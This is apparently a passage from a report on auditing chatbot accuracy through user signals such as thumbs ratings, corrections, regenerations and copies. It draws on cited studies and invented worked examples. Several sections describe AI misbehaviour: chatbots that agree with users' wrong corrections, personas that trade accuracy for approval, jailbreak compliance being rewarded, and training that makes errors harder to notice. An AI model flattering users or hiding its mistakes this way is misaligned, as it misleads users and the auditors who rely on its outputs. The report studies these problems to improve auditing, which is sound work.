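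Chang and colleagues also used these traces to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Models given only the text were right about 55% of the time, close to guessing, and adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The people had chosen subjects they didn't know well, and Chang and colleagues note that the answers usually contained no errors obvious to such readers. The improvement is therefore evidence about what people liked, but it doesn't show that they looked longer at false statements.

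The user's behavior after copying may be more informative. The bookkeeper who copies a formula and returns a minute later with an error message has tested it. If she doesn't return, the formula may have worked, or she may have given up. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) makes the same point about people who leave a conversation, some because they have what they came for and others because they have lost hope of getting it.

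Programming tools that complete a line as the user types have a clearer signal, because the user either accepts the suggestion or doesn't. *Reading Between the Lines* argues that this acceptance rate suits autocompletion but not chat, where people can use an answer without formally accepting it. Even with a clear record of acceptance, researchers would need grades to tell whether users accept correct answers more often than wrong ones.

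A study of copying could borrow the design of an experiment called *Is That Clear?* (2026). Participants reviewed 540 chatbot responses, 360 of which broke one of the task's constraints, and chose whether to use each response unchanged. They could also mark which of its three paragraphs needed changes. A copying study could similarly plant an error in one paragraph and see whether people leave that paragraph out. It should let them copy at once, though, because participants in *Is That Clear?* had to wait at least 20 seconds before they could confirm that they had read a response, which may have made them read more carefully than usual.

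### What users write when an answer is wrong

An analyst has to guess why a user regenerated or copied an answer, but in a follow-up correction the user often says what was wrong. If the employee writes "No, the limit is five days", an expert knows which claim to check and has a proposed answer to compare with the policy.

She can write this only if she has noticed the error, so corrections share the main weakness of thumbs ratings. Unlike a rating, however, a correction can get the user a better answer right away. The bookkeeper with the broken formula still needs one that works, and telling the chatbot what went wrong is a good way to get it. The employee who has just heard the true limit from a colleague already has what she needs, so she has little reason to correct the chatbot. Corrections should therefore be most common where a user can see that something is wrong but can't easily fix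 it herself.

Users' corrections are often blunt and sometimes doubtful. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) quotes messages to ChatGPT such as "thats still wrong" and "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence". Another user wrote "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong", which is weak evidence against the answer unless the friend is very reliable. Frustrated messages like these were among the strongest signs that a user would not continue, so someone who finds several errors may report only the first before leaving.

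Liu and colleagues sort users' reactions into four negative categories and one positive one, using a scheme from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). The examples below are invented.

| Category | What the user does | Example after the answer "ten days" |
|---|---|---|
| **Rephrasing** | Asks for the same thing again in other words | "How much unused holiday can I keep next year?" |
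| **Correction with a remedy** | Says what is wrong and how to put it right | "No, it's five." |
| **Correction without a remedy** | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That can't be right." |
| **Request for clarification** | Asks for something the answer left out | "Does my manager have to approve it?" |
| **Praise** | Approves of the answer | "Great, thanks!" |

The categories describe messages, not the accuracy of answers. A request for clarification may follow a correct but incomplete answer, and thanks may just be politeness. Rephrasing can mean that the chatbot misunderstood a vague question. Even the correction categories cover more than factual errors. If a user gets a good pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that message counts under this scheme as a correction that includes the fix.

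### How models find this feedback

Researchers can't read millions of conversations by hand, so they give a language model a description of the categories and have it sort the conversations. Liu and colleagues tested how well this works on two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots, so many of its users were testing the models. WildChat comes from a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations, and is closer to everyday use.

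The researchers first labelled every user message after the opening one in 109 conversations. Two of them independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74 for deciding whether a message was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for choosing among all the categories. People with written guidelines can apply the scheme fairly consistently.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, did much worse. It found only 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. It chose the right detailed category 49% of the time. A developer using this detector would miss most corrections. If it missed polite corrections more often than others, a change in how politely users write could look like a change in the chatbot's accuracy.

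Feedback is also extremely common under this scheme. In the WildChat conversations that the researchers labelled, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards, and most of it was negative. If nearly every follow-up counts as a complaint, auditors can't use the total to tell wrong answers from correct ones, so they need the narrower correction categories to measure accuracy.

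Some researchers measure tone instead. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model to score programmers' satisfaction, and manual reviewers agreed with it in over 87% of cases. The reviewers treated words such as "no" and "don't" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction with the previous answer, and thanks as a sign of satisfaction. But a programmer who writes "don't use a loop this time" may be giving a new instruction even though the previous program worked.

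*Reading Between the Lines* reports that its software often classified pasted error messages as negative in tone, so the researchers scored only the developer's own words. This is sensible for measuring mood, but it discards useful evidence about accuracy. An error message pasted straight after the chatbot supplied code is a good reason to suspect the code, even if the developer adds a cheerful "hmm, what now?" An audit should log these messages as a separate signal, though experts would still have to check them because the fault may lie elsewhere in the developer's program.

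After that adjustment, the software's labels matched human ones in 75% of cases overall and 85% for negative messages.

### Whether the feedback is too noisy

Liu and colleagues doubted that users' reactions reliably identified better answers. They found that people sometimes praised a chatbot for the wrong reasons. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of them were attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to break its own rules, and users encouraged the chatbot when it complied. A developer who treated praise as a sign of quality would reward the chatbot for complying.

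The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve answers. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. A reward model compared the two versions. On LMSYS, the version written with the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model was also given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't.

Training also gave mixed results. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on each kind of rewritten answer from both collections, which gave four comparisons. With the complaints, scores rose in three of the four on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, but fell in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions from real users. One possible reason is that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to guess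 at unstated wishes.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests fail to show it. They collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had a large and a small model revise each answer with and without seeing the complaint. A third model judged whether each revision addressed the complaint.

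They also ran a cleaner test with planted errors. A language model corrupted each of 500 good answers in four ways, which gave 2,000 flawed versions. The answers were mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. In one example, the model removed the condition from a database command, so the command would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. The model also wrote feedback describing each planted error.

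The last column of the table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the fixed revision, counting only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the one made without feedback did not. The judge saw the question and both revisions but not the complaint.

| | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real complaints, large model** | 89% | 70% | 34% |
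| **Real complaints, small model** | 53% | 26% | 54% |
| **Planted errors, large model** | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| **Planted errors, small model** | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |

Feedback helped in every row, yet the judge often chose the unfixed answer or called a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that models have difficulty recognising errors they can't fix unaided. They tested this by having the large model judge the small model's revisions. It picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error without help, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more style changes, which the judge seemed to favour.

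An LLM grader used to validate corrections is most likely to miss the errors that only the user noticed. When it misses one, it would mark a justified correction as a false alarm.

Another experiment with planted errors shows how much the detail in a correction is worth.

| What the model learned from the feedback | Large model fixed | Small model fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 86.3% | 49.2% |
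| **That something was wrong** | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| **What was wrong** | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| **How to fix it** | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is roughly what a developer would get from an accurate thumbs-down. For the small model, a full correction improved the result about three times as much. The simulated feedback came from the model that had planted the errors, so it was more reliable than real thumbs-downs and corrections are.

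The results for real complaints, 89% and 53%, are much less certain than those for planted errors. For real complaints, the judging model checked whether the revision did what the user asked, not whether the user was right. If a user wrongly insists that the answer is A and the revision changes it to A, the revision counts as a success. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call this measure "an approximation only". When people checked a sample, their verdicts agreed with the judging model's much less on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24 on 63 cases) than on planted errors (0.81 on 94), though the kappa paradox may account for part of the low figure.

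Those 1,000 complaints had also passed a filter, in which another model classified only 47.9% of the negative feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question and excluded personal wishes such as the vegan pasta. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of these decisions. So about half of the feedback coded as negative is weak evidence of whether an answer was good for people in general. Some of the rest concerns missing detail or poor structure, so the share about factual errors is smaller, though unknown.

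The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues used complaints mostly unfiltered, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues first removed those that reflected one person's taste. Biased judging can explain why feedback looked useless when the evaluator wasn't shown the complaint. It explains less well why Liu and colleagues' reward model was still evenly split when it was shown the complaint, although that model was an older and weaker evaluator.

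Filtering also seems to help in training. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat that they considered reliable and trained reward models directly on them. These models performed comparably to reward models trained in the usual way. All three studies concern whether users' reactions can improve a model's answers, but experts didn't check how often a user who says "that's wrong" is right in any of them.

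### OpenAI's classifier of interaction quality

OpenAI has applied the same idea on a much larger scale. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. GPT-5 labelled each interaction good, bad or unknown based on whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It was given up to ten messages before the sampled one and the two after it, and no person read the conversations.

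In late 2024, good interactions with ChatGPT were about three times as common as bad ones, and by July 2025 they were more than four times as common. Excluding unknowns, the good share, which is equivalent to a positivity rate, rose from about 75% to over 80%. This doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT's answers became more accurate, because people's use of it also changed over roughly the same period. Writing tasks fell from 36% to 24% of messages, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%.

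The ratio of good to bad interactions can differ between topics for reasons other than factual accuracy. It was highest, at more than seven to one, for self-expression, which includes greetings, role play and talk about relationships. The ratio was 2.7 for technical help, which includes programming and calculation, and 1.7 for making and analysing images and other media. A greeting can hardly be false, whereas users can easily see that a program crashes or that a picture has the wrong number of people in it. The low ratios may partly reflect such visible errors, and a topic with more hidden errors could have a higher ratio.

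Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the paper's methods, reports that OpenAI validated its classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations and that human annotators' agreement on these interaction quality labels had a kappa of only 0.13. The kappa paradox may again explain part of this low score. But Liu and colleagues' annotators reached 0.74 on conversations from similar sources, and the two human raters in *Reading Between the Lines* reached 0.72. Deciding whether a message contains a complaint is probably easier than deciding whether its writer was satisfied. OpenAI hasn't published the classifier's prompt, so outsiders can't test why agreement was low.

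The classifier's results do match thumbs ratings on one broad comparison. Chatterji and colleagues divided messages into asking for information or advice, requesting a piece of work, and expressing a thought or feeling. Answers to requests for information or advice scored highest on both the classifier and thumbs ratings. This comparison is between groups of messages rather than single answers, and both signals record how users felt, so the match isn't evidence that either one tracks accuracy.

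*Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested a similar approach against users' own reports of dissatisfaction, which are a better standard than an outsider's guess. Dissatisfaction was detectable "to some extent" from the user's next message. A change in how the user wrote seemed to be a useful clue. A classifier may therefore do better if it compares each message with the same user's earlier ones, because a user who always writes curtly isn't necessarily unhappy.

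A developer can use such signals to find problems without knowing exactly how reliable they are. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), a summary of a talk by an OpenAI employee, describes a system that counts messages such as "No, that's wrong" as negative feedback. Adding these inferred reactions gave OpenAI two to three times as much feedback and helped it notice that one of its model's personalities kept mentioning goblins and trolls. Any reader can see this fault of style, and the summary notes that the talk didn't really address how reliable the inferred feedback was. The system also covers only people who let OpenAI train on their conversations.

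### Users who write nothing more

At Google, about a third of conversations consisted of a single request, so they had no follow-up message in which the user could correct the answer. Those users may have been satisfied, or they may have believed a wrong answer. Leaving these conversations out over-represents difficult tasks, because people who are having trouble write more. Conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with about four for neutral ones.

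Treating any reply as a good sign creates the opposite problem. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained chatbots to produce messages like those that had drawn a reply, a long reply or a cheerful one. Human judges preferred the version trained to get long replies to the original by 12 percentage points. The version trained to get any reply produced the most controversial messages, perhaps because people respond to provocation. The version trained to get long and joyful replies reduced the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%. None of these signals measured whether what the chatbot said was true.

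### Grading a correction

Users' corrections can be mistaken, and the chatbot's reaction can make the mistake hard to see. Suppose the chatbot correctly tells the employee that she can carry over five days. She remembers ten from a previous job and writes, "No, it's ten." The chatbot apologises and agrees, and she thanks it. A system that rates each answer by the user's next message will log a complaint against the correct answer and praise for the wrong one. The apology isn't evidence that the first answer was wrong, because chatbots tend to agree with users who contradict them.

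Experts should therefore grade the original answer before they see what the user wrote, as they would for a thumbs rating. They should then read the correction and record whether it alleges a factual error and, separately, whether the allegation is true. If the chatbot says ten days, the user says eight and both are wrong, the user has caught a real error, but the user's figure should not be added to a list of reference answers.

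The expert also has to decide which answer the user meant. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback always refers to the latest answer, but they acknowledge that people sometimes return to an earlier one. Under that assumption, if a user writes "the figure you gave me before was wrong" after a good paragraph, the complaint would be counted against that paragraph and add a false alarm to the data.

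These distinctions can change the result substantially. Suppose a detector finds 200 messages that fit the two correction categories. Experts decide that 100 of them ask for something different, like the vegan recipe, and that the original answers to those were correct. The other 100 allege a factual error, and 80 of these are right. If the remaining 20 original answers were correct too, 40% of the detected corrections followed a wrong answer, compared with 80% of those that alleged an error. Reporting only the first figure underrates users' corrections, and a team that reports only the second must also say that it discarded half the messages.

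## Comparing the signals on the same graded answers

A team has to test thumbs-downs, corrections, regenerations and copies against the same set of expert grades to find out which is the best guide to accuracy. It can't find this out by comparing figures from separate studies, because each study had its own chatbot, users and graders.

The closest published comparison comes from Asta, an assistant for scientists made by the Allen Institute for AI. For *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade about 10,000 of Asta's literature reports as high or low quality. They compared the grades with clicks on links to cited papers, and cross-tabulated grades and thumbs ratings for 138 reports. Their counts imply these shares:

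| Reports | Share graded low |
|---|---|
| **All graded reports** | 14% |
| **With a link click** | 10% |
| **With a thumbs-up (100 reports)** | 14% |
| **With a thumbs-down (38 reports)** | 42% |

A thumbs-up seems to have carried almost no information about the grade, while reports with a thumbs-down were three times as likely to be poor. Haddad and colleagues chose link clicks as their main measure of success because clicks are more common than ratings and better predict whether a user returns. Thumbs-downs would be more useful for finding poor reports. But 38 is a small number, and the grader was a language model judging general quality. The researchers also used the thumbs ratings to check the grader, rather than using the grader to check the ratings.

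### Setting up a fair test

A random sample would contain few answers with the rarer signals, so the team should sample by signal and then weight the grades to represent the whole log, as it would for thumbs ratings alone.

One answer can have several signals, so the sampling groups should be combinations, such as "disliked and corrected". Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed a prostate cancer study with this structure in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. Complete results from a blood test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound were available for 403 men, with eight possible combinations of results. The staff running each test didn't know the other results, and a biopsy was the reference standard for all three. For each combination, the analysis applied the cancer rate among biopsied men to the men who had no biopsy.

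A chatbot log has more groups, because three rating states (up, down or none) and three yes-or-no behavioural signals make 24 combinations, many with few answers. The team can merge the rare ones as long as it still knows each answer's chance of being selected.

Graders should again see the conversation only up to the answer, or they would find more errors in corrected answers than in equally bad answers that nobody corrected. If they change a grade after reading the correction, the comparison must exclude the new grade. This rule may make corrections look slightly less accurate than they are, since graders may miss an error that the user spotted. One remedy is to give graders a neutral prompt, such as "check the number of days", for every answer in the sample, whether or not the user objected.

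The team also has to set its definitions in advance. If it discards detected corrections that don't point out an error, such as requests for a vegan recipe, it should also discard thumbs-downs that aren't about accuracy, or else count both signals as logged. Conversations that ended after one answer should stay in the data as uncorrected, because leaving them out would exaggerate the share of errors that users correct.

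### Four signals in 100,000 answers

The table uses the earlier example of a chatbot with 100,000 answers and 10,000 errors. All the counts are invented to show the method and are not estimates of how real users behave. The counts for corrections, regenerations and copies are new here.

| Signal | Answers with the signal | Wrong answers among them | Error rate | Ratio to the overall 10% | Share of all errors |
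|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thumbs-down** | 510 | 150 | 29% | 2.9 | 1.5% |
| **Correction** | 2,000 | 900 | 45% | 4.5 | 9% |
| **Regeneration** | 3,000 | 600 | 20% | 2.0 | 6% |
| **Copy** | 15,000 | 1,200 | 8% | 0.8 | 12% |

Corrections do best here on both measures that matter for finding errors. A reviewer who reads 500 corrected answers would find about 225 errors, compared with 147 in 500 disliked answers, 100 in 500 regenerated answers and 50 in 500 random answers.

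Copying, by contrast, suggests that an answer is correct, because copied answers are less likely than average to be wrong. The 12% is the share of errors that users copied, so a lower figure would be better. Those 1,200 wrong answers may still deserve attention, since people probably used many of them. The absence of a copy is almost useless as a warning, because 10.4% of uncopied answers are wrong, barely more than the overall rate.

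Thumbs-downs and regenerations are harder to rank. An answer with a thumbs-down is more likely to be wrong than a regenerated one, but regenerations flag four times as many errors. Across all 100,000 answers, phi is 0.17 for corrections, 0.06 for regenerations, 0.05 for thumbs-downs and −0.03 for copies. Phi is slightly higher for regenerations than for thumbs-downs because regenerations are more common, but that doesn't help a reviewer who has time to read only 500 answers.

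### Whether a second signal adds information

For a team that already collects thumbs ratings, the value of also collecting corrections depends on how much the two signals overlap. Suppose 120 answers have both a thumbs-down and a correction, and 90 of those answers are wrong.

| | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thumbs-down and correction** | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| **Correction only** | 1,880 | 810 | 43% |
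| **Thumbs-down only** | 390 | 60 | 15% |
| **Neither** | 97,610 | 9,040 | 9% |

Most of the thumbs-down's value as a sign of error comes from answers that users also corrected. Answers with a thumbs-down but no correction are wrong 15% of the time, still above the 9% for answers with neither signal.

With real data, the team can fit two logistic regressions, which predict the chance that an answer is wrong. One uses only the rating, and the other adds the correction:

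log-odds of an error = *b₀* + *b₁*(thumbs-down) + *b₂*(thumbs-up) + *b₃*(correction)

Corrections may be common in programming simply because users can see that code fails, so both models should include the topic. The larger model will always fit the original data at least as well, so the team should compare them on graded answers that were not used to fit either model, applying the sampling weights. A practical score is the number of errors among the 510 answers that each model ranks as most suspicious. In the example, the model using thumbs alone would find 150 errors, the one using corrections alone 230, and the one using both 258. Adding corrections to thumbs therefore finds 108 more errors, compared with only 28 more from adding thumbs to corrections.

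The same people may supply both signals. If a few hundred outspoken users do most of the rating and correcting, and they also ask unusually hard questions, a thumbs-down may partly reflect who is rating rather than whether the answer is wrong. The held-out answers should therefore come from users who aren't in the fitting data. The model can also include each user's past behaviour. Haddad and colleagues controlled for each user's number of earlier queries, earlier clicks and usual click rate when predicting clicks.

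Chang and colleagues made a similar comparison in their study of mouse and eye movements, though they predicted preference rather than accuracy. Movement data contributed more to their model than answer length did, and adding the identity of the most active users didn't help. However, they used all their data to choose the 50 most useful features. Auditors should choose features using only the fitting data, so that the held-out answers remain a fair test.

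### Errors that every signal misses

A mistake can prompt a thumbs-down, a correction or a regeneration only if the user notices it. Combining these signals therefore helps only with errors that users notice but report in different ways.

The overlap between signals may seem to offer a way to count the missing errors. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Engineers use the same method for product defects. As *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains, it requires the number of defects that each of two inspectors found alone and the number both found. Applied to the 150 disliked errors, the 900 corrected errors and the 90 that are in both groups, it gives

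150 × 900 / 90 = 1,500 errors

The true number is 10,000. The method assumes that every error is equally likely to receive a given signal. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) notes that two lists can become dependent when some individuals are harder to capture, even if one capture doesn't affect the other. Suppose users notice only 1,500 errors, dislike 10% of those and independently correct 60%. That would produce the counts above, and the formula would correctly estimate the number of noticed errors. Splitting the data by topic can reduce the problem, but the estimate will still leave out the 8,500 errors users didn't notice.

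Experts therefore have to grade answers that have no warning signal. Lawyers do a similar check when they search for documents relevant to a case. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes an "elusion test", in which reviewers read a random sample of the documents the search left out and report how many were relevant.

Suppose 5,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 answers have a thumbs-down, a correction or a regeneration, and 1,400 of those 5,000 are wrong. Experts grade a random sample of 400 from the other 95,000 and find 36 errors, or 9%. This implies about 8,550 errors among the answers with none of the three signals, so about 14% of all errors have at least one signal. The 95% interval for the 9% error rate is 6.2% to 11.8%, which gives a range of 11% to 19% for the share of errors with a signal.

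The prostate study shows the problem with checking too few people in this group. Only one of the 221 men who tested negative on all three tests had a biopsy. The simplest correction applies his result to the other 220, so the estimated number of cancers among them can only be 0 or 220. Day and colleagues advise giving the reference test to a random share of people with negative results.

Without such checks, a team can still compare signals without knowing the total number of errors. Corrections, for example, cover six times as many errors as thumbs-downs (900 against 150). *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* planned such ratios because only patients with a positive test had a reference result. It also reported absolute figures, assuming that disease would be almost absent in patients who were negative on three tests. A similar assumption about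 unflagged chatbot answers would overlook 86% of the errors.

### Signals that move when accuracy doesn't

A signal that works well within one version may be a poor way to compare versions. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors see two anonymous chatbots' answers side by side. To save money, the site randomly replaced some new answers with ones that the same model had given earlier to the same prompt. New answers appeared gradually as the model wrote them, but stored ones usually appeared in full in under a second.

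Stored answers received 62% fewer thumbs-ups and 86% more thumbs-downs than new answers from the same model to the same prompt. When Chen and colleagues compared identical texts, voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to label a text "incorrect" when it was a stored answer. A developer who introduced this kind of storage along with a new model could easily mistake the worse ratings for a loss of accuracy. The effect on thumbs was smaller when both answers on the screen were stored, so it might also be smaller in an ordinary chatbot that shows one answer at a time.

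Speed affects corrections too, because users who leave can't write them. On the same site, each doubling of the waiting time lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the drop was in the slowest fifth of conversations. If corrections fell in proportion, one doubling would reduce the 2,000 corrections in the example to about 1,890 with no change in accuracy.

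Copies and regenerations depend even more directly on the product's design. A chatbot that inserts text into a document will have fewer copies, and one that offers five slogans at once will have fewer regenerations. Users' habits also change with experience. In Asta's paper-search tool, link clicks fell by 24% between a user's first and fourth queries, apparently because people learned to get what they needed from the results page.

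None of these rates is safe to compare before and after a redesign. If only the model changes, corrections that claim a factual error are probably the most comparable, since an expert can check the claim. Thumbs and copies are more affected by changes in answer length and tone. But even corrections will fall if the new model is better at making wrong answers sound right. When the interface and the model change together, the team can give a random group of users the old model in the new interface. Any difference in behaviour between this group and users who keep the old model and interface is then due to the redesign.

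### Training targets and repeat audits

Corrections were the best signal in the invented example, so a developer might train the next model to receive fewer of them. But corrections could fall either because the model makes fewer mistakes or because its mistakes are harder to notice. If users noticed 750 errors instead of 1,500 and still corrected 60% of them, corrections would drop from 900 to 450 even if accuracy stayed at 90%.

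| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers** | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Corrections of wrong answers** | 900 | 450 |
| **Corrections of correct answers** | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| **All corrections** | 2,000 | 1,550 |
| **Error rate of corrected answers** | 45% | 29% |
| **Share of all errors corrected** | 9% | 4.5% |

The chatbot is just as inaccurate as before, but a dashboard would show 22.5% fewer corrections, which looks like progress. A correction has also become a weaker sign of an error. Keeping thumbs ratings out of training wouldn't protect the ratings from this problem, because users who don't notice an error won't dislike the answer either.

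Choosing a chatbot persona by user satisfaction could lead a developer to reject the most accurate one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created personas by giving one model different instructions, then measured its accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user kept challenging its answers. The model scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible. About 400 people then used the personas to discuss policy or improve their emails, and they rated the most accurate one less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

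Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in the same ratings between the most agreeable persona and the uninstructed model. With only about 50 people per persona in each task, they could have missed a modest difference. The accuracy scores also come from different questions than the ones people discussed, so the study doesn't show how users rate individual wrong answers.

Training directly on users' reactions can also have mixed effects. Liu and colleagues trained two small models towards answers users had praised and away from those they had complained about. On the harder of two benchmarks, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with feedback from one collection of conversations and to 24.3 with feedback from another. The other model's scores rose. The benchmarks measure general quality, so these results don't show how accuracy changed.

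A developer should repeat the audit whenever a signal enters training, as thumbs ratings did before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. A redesign, a marked change in the model's style or an influx of new users is also a good reason to repeat it. The repeat can be smaller. Grading 150 corrected answers from each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in their error rate from 45% to 29%. The team also needs new grades for answers with no warning signal, because errors that have become harder to notice will be among them.
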